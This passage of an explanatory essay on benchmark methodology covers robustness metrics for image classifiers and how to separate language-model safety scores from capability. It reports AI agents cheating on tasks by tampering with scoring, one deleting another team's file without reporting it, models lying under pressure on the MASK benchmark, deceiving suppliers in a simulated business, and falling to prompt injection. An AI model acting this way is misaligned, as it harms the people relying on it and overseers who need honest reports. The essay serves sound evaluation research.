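
The two measures can disagree, as they do for random noise and a later network, ResNet-50.

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean pictures | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Error on noisy pictures | 88.6% | about 71% |
| Points of accuracy lost to noise | 45 | 47 |
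| Corruption error | 100 | 80 |
| Relative corruption error | 100 | 104 |

Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 had an average corruption error of 76.7 but a relative corruption error of 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the apparent progress in robustness. Some newer networks improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50 was only one percentage point more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images, but its relative corruption error was 88.6.

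This subtraction assumes a classifier that gains one point on clean pictures should also gain one point on corrupted ones. There is no particular reason to expect that, and an inaccurate network like AlexNet has fewer correct answers to lose. The next group of researchers estimated the expected gain from data instead.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some of their test sets contained new, unaltered photographs. ImageNetV2, for example, repeats the process that produced the original test pictures, yet models score lower on it. Using 78 standard models, with no special training for robustness, they fitted a line that predicts accuracy on such a shifted test set from accuracy on the ordinary one. A model's effective robustness is its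 distance above that line:

effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy).

The function β is a straight line on a scale of log odds:

β(x) = expit(w × logit(x) + b),

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)), expit reverses that conversion, and the data determine w and b. Predictions on this scale can never exceed 100%, which avoids the ceiling problem of a straight line through raw scores.

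Taori and colleagues give the example of a model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary set to 75% on the shifted set, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. If the fitted line has w = 1 and b = −ln 2, it predicts that the odds of a correct answer halve on the shifted set. The first model's odds on the ordinary set are 4 to 1, so the line predicts 2 to 1, or 66.7%, and the model's effective robustness is 8.3 points. The line predicts 81.8% for the second model, so its effective robustness is −5.8 points, even though it is one point more accurate than the first on the shifted set.

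The line fitted the standard models extremely well. On ImageNetV2, its r² (the share of variance it explains) rounded to 1.00. Most models trained specifically for robustness also lay close to the line. The main exceptions were models trained on much more data, and even the best of the highly accurate ones were only about one to two points above it.

Taori and colleagues also warned that a training method can raise effective robustness while making a model less accurate on both test sets. This happened on a test that uses the worst frame from a short stretch of video. Models trained to resist adversarial attacks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but in the ResNet-50 models the training had lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points. They therefore recommend also reporting the plain change in accuracy on the shifted test set.

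*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how general the trend was, using more than 3,000 trained models. For 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10.2, a set of small images, r² was 0.997. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

In some cases, accuracy on familiar data didn't predict accuracy on new data well enough to give a trend line from which to measure robustness. Among models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy on slides from a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data and irrelevant features can make the correlation between the two accuracies negative.

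### CLIP rises above the line

OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions. It can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet's labels, by choosing the category name that best fits each picture. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, reported that CLIP shrank the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost 6 points of accuracy, compared with the 12 that earlier models typically lost.

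Chance cannot explain a difference of that size. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, so a model with 70% accuracy has a standard error of about half a point. Unreliable residuals are therefore a much smaller worry here than for a safety test with a few dozen tasks.

CLIP is also a real case in which two scores that had correlated almost perfectly stopped doing so. Ordinary accuracy predicted ImageNetV2 accuracy so well in 2020 partly because the models that set the trend had all trained on the same data. CLIP was trained differently, and the residual measured the effect.

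However, a residual can also vanish without real loss of robustness. When Radford and colleagues adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled training pictures, its ordinary accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while its average accuracy on shifted pictures fell only slightly. Nearly all of its effective robustness disappeared, because the line now predicted a higher score on shifted pictures.

### Which part of CLIP's training made the difference?

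CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness, including the captions, the amount of data and the kind of pictures.

To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They trained some models on the pictures with this text, as was done for CLIP, and others on the same pictures with ordinary category labels. Both groups of models fell on roughly the same line relating accuracy to robustness, so captions alone did not add robustness. They then trained a model on YFCC, a more varied collection of Flickr photographs, and used the captions only to find category names. Its effective robustness was close to that of a CLIP model trained on the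 same collection. Earlier work had shown that removing pictures at random lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the variety of the training pictures was the main cause of CLIP's robustness.

A later study of four CLIP models with identical architectures also found that the choice of data mattered more than its volume (*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). However, it measured resistance to attacks rather than effective robustness.

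Fang and colleagues also found that some wordings of the category names raised CLIP's effective robustness only because they lowered its accuracy, and that mixing in random guesses had the same effect. Suppose a model exactly on the invented line, with accuracies of 80% and 66.7%, guesses at random on half the pictures. With 1,000 categories, random guesses are almost never right, so the accuracies fall to about 40% and 33.3%. The line predicts 25% for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy, so guessing has raised the model's effective robustness by 8.3 points.

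### The gain shrinks with a second baseline

In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues questioned using ImageNet accuracy as the only baseline. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted set. The YFCC models looked more robust when the baseline was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when it was accuracy on YFCC pictures. Each group scores lower on the baseline test that doesn't match its training data, which lowers its predicted score on the shifted set and makes it look more robust.

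They therefore predicted shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests at once:

β(x, y) = expit(w<sub>x</sub> × logit(x) + w<sub>y</sub> × logit(y) + b),

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two tests. They made the same comparison with LAION, a large collection of captioned pictures. The table gives average effective robustness over four shifted test sets, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Models trained on | ImageNet baseline only | Both baselines |
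|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and YFCC | ImageNet | −1.57 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet and YFCC | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet and LAION | ImageNet | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| ImageNet and LAION | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The second baseline also made the predictions much more accurate. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other artwork, r² for the LAION comparison rose from 0.216 to 0.982. But larger LAION models that the group had downloaded and not used to fit the trend still scored 7.5 points above the prediction on ImageNet-R, down from 39.8.

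The result depends on which models the trend line is fitted to, as well as on the choice of test. Shi and colleagues fitted each line to all the models in a comparison, so ImageNet models fell below it and LAION models above it, 11 points apart on average. Fitting the line only to standard ImageNet models, as the 2020 study did, would put those models close to the line and make the LAION models' gain look larger.

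This result is compatible with the finding that varied data makes CLIP robust. With ImageNet accuracy as the baseline, effective robustness measures how much better a model handles unusual pictures than an ImageNet classifier of equal accuracy, and varied data provides that advantage. Much of the advantage disappears when the baseline also includes a test drawn from the model's own training data. The remaining question is whether the model generalises unusually far beyond what it has seen. Radford and colleagues had already found a sign that it doesn't. CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training data, and a simple statistical model working from raw pixels did better.

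Someone choosing a classifier for varied photographs would care about the first result, while someone studying how networks generalise would care more about the second. Neither baseline is right for every purpose, so a residual near zero doesn't prove that an improvement was fake.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires full knowledge of each model's training data. They also note that a "shifted" test may no longer be very unusual for a model trained on much of the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) raises the same concern about other standard tests, which may be too easy for CLIP because its training data could contain similar pictures.

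### Did researchers abandon the adjusted metrics?

This history is part of why Ren and colleagues doubt that rules for using a benchmark will last. They write that early corruption research proposed metrics that controlled for capability, but that later work "drifted away from these metrics" towards tests that correlate more with capability.

The CLIP paper, which they cite as an example of this drift, is a poor choice because it reports effective robustness and discusses it at length. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) would be a better example, since it summarises its corruption results with average error and corruption error, neither of which subtracts clean error. However, *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) still lists relative corruption error as a basic metric beside the unadjusted one. These examples don't show how common either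 practice is, but researchers clearly did not stop adjusting for accuracy altogether, since effective robustness is a more careful way of doing so.

The warning is more convincing against people who quote unadjusted scores. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.979 between accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an earlier classifier had misclassified them. Unadjusted ImageNet-A scores are therefore open to safetywashing.

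The meaning of "effective robustness" has also changed. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) defines it as shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, with no fitted line. By that definition, AlexNet keeps 20% of its accuracy on noisy pictures and ResNet-50 keeps 38%, so ResNet-50 looks much more robust, whereas it looked slightly less robust by relative corruption error. The ratio can also rise with accuracy alone. Two models on the invented line, with ordinary accuracies of 80% and 90%, both have an effective robustness of zero by the 2020 definition, but they keep 83% and 91% of their accuracy. The 2026 paper avoids this problem in a separate comparison, which uses versions saved during training to match models at equal ordinary accuracy.

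### Why language-model safety is harder

Image researchers could fit a convincing line between accuracy and robustness because they had many comparable models. Shi and colleagues used more than 100 for each comparison, many created by training on different portions of the data. Nobody can afford to train 100 leading language models for this purpose, and studies of language-model safety usually use a few dozen models from a handful of developers.

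ImageNet and ImageNetV2 also pose the same task, with the same categories to choose from. People do about equally well on both, so an ideal model would have no gap between its two scores. A mathematics score and a rate of refusing harmful requests aren't related in this way. A model with a perfect mathematics score could refuse every harmful request or none, so there is no natural refusal rate for the line to approach.

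Image researchers also had a clear group of standard models to define the baseline. Nearly every released chat model, by contrast, has had some safety training, so a line fitted to chat models already includes the average effect of that training. A model on the line would have a residual of zero even if its developer had made it much safer. Base models have not had this training, but they don't hold conversations in the same way, so they are a poor substitute. Developers also rarely publish their training data, which rules out the correction that Shi and colleagues used.

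Language researchers also disagree on how to measure robustness. A survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), lists accuracy on shifted data and the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy as separate metrics. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reviewed work on probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and found that no two studies used the same combination of shifted datasets. Anyone who publishes a residual safety score should therefore name the models and capability tests used to fit the line.

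## Can safety be measured without subtracting capability afterwards?

Fitting a trend line between safety scores and capability takes many comparable models, and even a good fit leaves a remainder that is hard to interpret. To avoid mistaking capability for safety, researchers can instead design a test that extra knowledge doesn't help a model pass, compare one model before and after applying a safety method, compare models that are about equally capable, or publish several figures rather than a single correlation.

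### MASK compares a model's statements with its beliefs

RMS calibration error leaves accuracy out of the measurement of calibration, and the MASK benchmark attempts the same for honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, wrote 1,500 examples, each about a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (Richard Ren also led the 2024 study.) For each example they do the following:

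1. They give the model a pressure prompt, a realistic request that creates an incentive to state something false. It might ask for a press statement that the true figure would spoil.
2. They ask the model about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no one. If the answers agree, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model works out what each answer implies about the proposition, and a program compares the results.

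A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. Evading the question does not count as a lie, and neither does any answer from a model with no consistent belief. The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Accuracy is a separate score that compares the model's belief with the truth.

The paper gives the number of models as 30, though its full results list 32. Lie rates ranged from 13.1% for Llama 3.2 1B to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 of the models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. By the same approximation as before, the 95% interval for the honesty correlation is −0.81 to −0.25.

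MASK therefore answers the objection that a safety score ought to rise with capability. It scores knowledge, which ought to rise, separately from honesty, so a developer who trains a larger model can't present a gain in knowledge as a gain in honesty. A lie rate is also meaningful for a single model, whichever other models the researchers tested, although its correlation with compute still depends on which models are in the sample.

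Ren, Agarwal and colleagues also give evidence that most benchmark papers omit. Hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels in 86.4% of cases. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had told the truth, its answers matched their labels 83.6% of the time. Models that more strongly preferred honest outcomes in a separate test also lied less often.

### Can a weak model look honest?

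A model without consistent beliefs cannot lie by this definition, so incoherence raises the score. Llama 3.2 1B has the best honesty score, 86.9%, but it openly stated its belief in only 13.9% of examples. The other 73 percentage points of its score come from examples where it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often, which could by itself produce a negative correlation between honesty and scale.

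Their results for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, which comes in seven sizes, help show how much of the trend this explains. The last column is calculated from the first two.

| Parameters | Lies | States its belief | Neither | Lies as a share of clear answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 15.4% | 15.9% | 68.7% | 49% |
| 1.5 billion | 26.9% | 25.7% | 47.4% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 33.8% | 30.7% | 35.5% | 52% |
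| 7 billion | 39.0% | 28.9% | 32.1% | 57% |
| 14 billion | 47.7% | 26.5% | 25.8% | 64% |
| 32 billion | 43.9% | 28.7% | 27.4% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 49.2% | 23.2% | 27.6% | 68% |

Up to 3 billion parameters, lies and honest statements both become more common, as one would expect if the models were simply getting better at holding a belief and giving a clear answer. Above that size, this explanation accounts for much less of the change, because lies rise by another 15 points while honest statements fall by about half as much.

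Other families are less regular. In both Llama 3.1 and Qwen 1.5, lies make up about 56% of clear answers from the smallest and largest models, and a higher share at sizes in between.

When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues left out every example in which a model had no belief, the correlation stayed negative but became weaker. They also tried a stricter score, repeating each pressure prompt ten times and counting a lie if the model lied even once. This raised Llama 3.2 1B's lie rate from 13.1% to 35.8% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%, so the small model lost just over half of its lead. With both changes, the correlation disappeared. The results are therefore good evidence that scale did not make these models more honest, but only weak evidence that it made them less honest.

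Capability may also affect the score in another way, because MASK separates honesty from accuracy but not from every other ability. A model that loses track of what a press statement is for will not put a convincing falsehood in it, even if it is willing to lie.

A model could also score 100% on honesty by evading every pressure prompt. Reports of the honesty score should therefore include the share of openly honest answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest share, at 47.6%, although seven less capable models lie less often.

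### One model, before and after

Researchers can find out whether a safety method works by running the same test on one model before and after applying the method. This removes most confounders and needs no sample of other models. As examples of differential progress, Ren and colleagues cite some methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable. A before-and-after comparison is the natural evidence for that claim.

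Comparing a model with itself on the same questions also reduces noise. Suppose a model fails 300 of 1,000 questions, and a safety method corrects 80 of those failures but causes 30 new ones. The failure rate falls from 30% to 25%. Because only 110 results changed, the standard error of the improvement is about 1.0 percentage point. It would be about 2.0 percentage points if the two tests had used different questions.

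The MASK paper includes two experiments of this type on Llama 2 models. One adds an instruction to be honest and truthful. The other uses LoRRA, which trains small additions to the network that push its internal activations towards those it has when prompted to be honest.

| Method | Gain in honesty score, 7 billion parameters | Gain, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be honest | 12.2 points | 8.8 points |
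| LoRRA | 6.6 points | 13.1 points |

Neither method eliminated lying. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues report these gains but not whether capability changed. This omission matters because weaker models lie less on MASK, so a method could raise the honesty score by damaging the model. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the lie rate is 5.2 points lower at 3 billion parameters than at 7 billion, a difference not much smaller than LoRRA's gain on the smaller Llama. Part of the gains could also come from evasive answers, which count in the model's favour.

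A before-and-after test should report at least the changes in how often the model lies, how often it gives openly honest answers, and how it scores on ordinary capability tests. Later work that uses MASK to develop methods, such as *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), should report the same changes. For a method that trains models to refuse, the test should also report the share of harmless requests refused.

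This design cannot show that one company's model is safer than another's, or that a method that works on a 7-billion-parameter model will work on a leading model. Outsiders can add an instruction to a closed model but cannot remove its safety training. If the method teaches the model to recognise tests, the second score will overstate the model's safety.

### Will researchers keep to the rule?

Ren and colleagues doubt that people would keep to a rule of holding the model fixed once a benchmark became popular. Everyone who quotes the benchmark in a paper, model announcement or press release would have to follow the rule, and a company with a new model to sell has a reason not to. A benchmark with a low capability correlation offers some protection even when people ignore the rule, because making a model more capable does not reliably raise the score.

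However, this protection is weaker than it sounds, because designers can get a low correlation by choosing which models to include, writing a short and noisy test, or picking a metric such as R-Judge's specificity. Readers can't easily spot any of these from the published correlation.

A benchmark's correlation with general capability can also start low and rise later, as TruthfulQA's did. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues recall that larger models at first did worse on it because they repeated misconceptions more often. Under a rule that favors low correlation, TruthfulQA would therefore have counted as a good safety benchmark when it was new, and researchers who adopted it for that reason would have kept using it as the correlation rose.

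Readers can at least see when a paper breaks the fixed-model rule by comparing a new model with last year's instead of comparing two versions of one named model. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the test. Reviewers and journalists can enforce this rule more easily than they can judge whether 26 models were a fair sample. The two rules are compatible, so the danger of erosion is a reason to want both.

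### Comparing equally capable models

Buyers and regulators have to choose between finished models, so a before-and-after test doesn't help them much. They can compare models of similar capability instead. If two models do equally well on capability tests and one cheats far more often, capability probably doesn't explain the difference.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has suitable data. One of its 17 benchmarks covers 20 models and measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting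 it.

Interpreting the cheating rates below requires considering how capable the models are. The capability index comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Cheating rate | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | about 62 (second) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | first |
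| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 59 |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% | 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | probably 50 or below |

Most of the index figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is its predecessor's 57 plus its reported gain of 5 points.

In the October ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and the next model scored 50. Grok 4.7 had been available for a month, so if Artificial Analysis ranked it, it scored 50 or less. In August, *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave its predecessor 61, level with one of OpenAI's leading models, but that score used an older version of the index and isn't comparable.

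GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7 are therefore a poor match. The difference between 0.8% and 50.9% matters to anyone choosing between them, but the models are probably at least 12 points apart in capability and come from different developers, so nobody can tell from this pair how much of the difference is due to safety training.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon are a better match, with index scores of 59 and 60. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's cheating rate, and the lowest rate for any Gemini 4 model is 8.0%, so Opus 5.5 probably cheats less at about the same capability. The difference between Opus 5.5 (4.1%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) is small enough to be chance.

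Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 can also be matched for capability on a single task. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), each model ran a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. Over six runs, Grok 4.7 averaged $10,537 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, so ability at this kind of work doesn't explain why Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs.

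Matching models on one task is risky because a single task is a noisy measure of general capability. Suppose developer A's models average 40 on true capability and developer B's average 60, and one model from each scores 50 on a test with a reliability of 0.6. The best estimate of each model's true capability lies between its own score and its developer's average, which gives 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 for A's model and 60 − 0.6 × 10 = 54 for B's. The "matched" models are probably 8 points apart. With a reliability of 0.95, the gap would be only 1 point. Noise in the capability score therefore distorts matching as well as subtraction.

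The choice of safety test can reverse the result for a matched pair. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Eastmoney's Chinese news report *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026) says attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. These were the lowest rates of any models, and the Claude models ranked behind them. So Carbon appears to be less safe than Opus 5.5 on cheating but safer on prompt injection. A low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tasks also did not carry over to honest dealing in the vending-machine business, where Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 invented price histories to deceive suppliers, while Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments from them.

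A few pairs are weak evidence. Even if capability and safety training made no difference, one model in each pair would come out ahead by chance, so reaching significance at the usual 5% level would take six pairs with differences all in the same direction. Those six would not count as independent if they were drawn repeatedly from the same two companies.

Cheating is also hard to detect. AISI has a language model review the full record of each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. If more capable agents cheat in ways that are harder to notice, a comparison across capability levels would make them look better than they are. An advantage of comparing equally capable models is that it reduces this problem.

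### Publishing more than a correlation

At least four safety benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 report how their scores relate to capability, each using a different measure of it: training compute for MASK, LMArena ratings for *PropensityBench*, Epoch AI's index for Petrova and Burden's scenarios, and a multilingual version of MMLU for *XL-SafetyBench*. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that good honesty scores on MASK probably come more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from pretraining, whereas Petrova and Burden's alignment score rises clearly with capability.

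None of them calculates a capability score in the way the 2024 study proposed, so a reader can't compare their correlations with one another or with the 0.40 cut-off. The recommendation to publish a correlation has had some effect, but a lone correlation leaves most of the objections unanswered. A fuller report would include:

- **The raw failure rate of each model**, which is what users experience.
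- **The slope**, which bears most directly on safetywashing.
- **The correlation within each model family**, which removes differences between developers.
- **An interval**, preferably from resampling developers.
- **The full list of models**, with the reasons for including them, so that others can leave some out and recalculate.

Calculated from MASK's published scores, the rank correlation between model size and honesty within families is −0.96 for Qwen 2.5, −1.00 for Llama 2, −0.50 for Llama 3.1 and −0.40 for Qwen 1.5. All four are negative, like the pooled correlation of −0.60, so the trend is not just a difference between developers, although three of the families have only three or four models.

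The slope can show an effect that the rank correlation misses. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the lie rate rises by about 15 points for each tenfold increase in size. The rise is only about 9 points when lies are counted as a share of clear answers, which removes the advantage of incoherent models. Incoherence therefore accounts for roughly two fifths of the trend. The rank correlation is −0.96 both times because the order of the seven models does not change.

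Reporting more figures also gives developers more to choose from, and they will publicize the most flattering one. Benchmark designers can limit this by naming the main figure before they run the test. For a claim that a product is safer, the main figure should be the raw failure rate. For a claim that a safety method works, it should be the change in that rate on a fixed model, reported with the change in capability.
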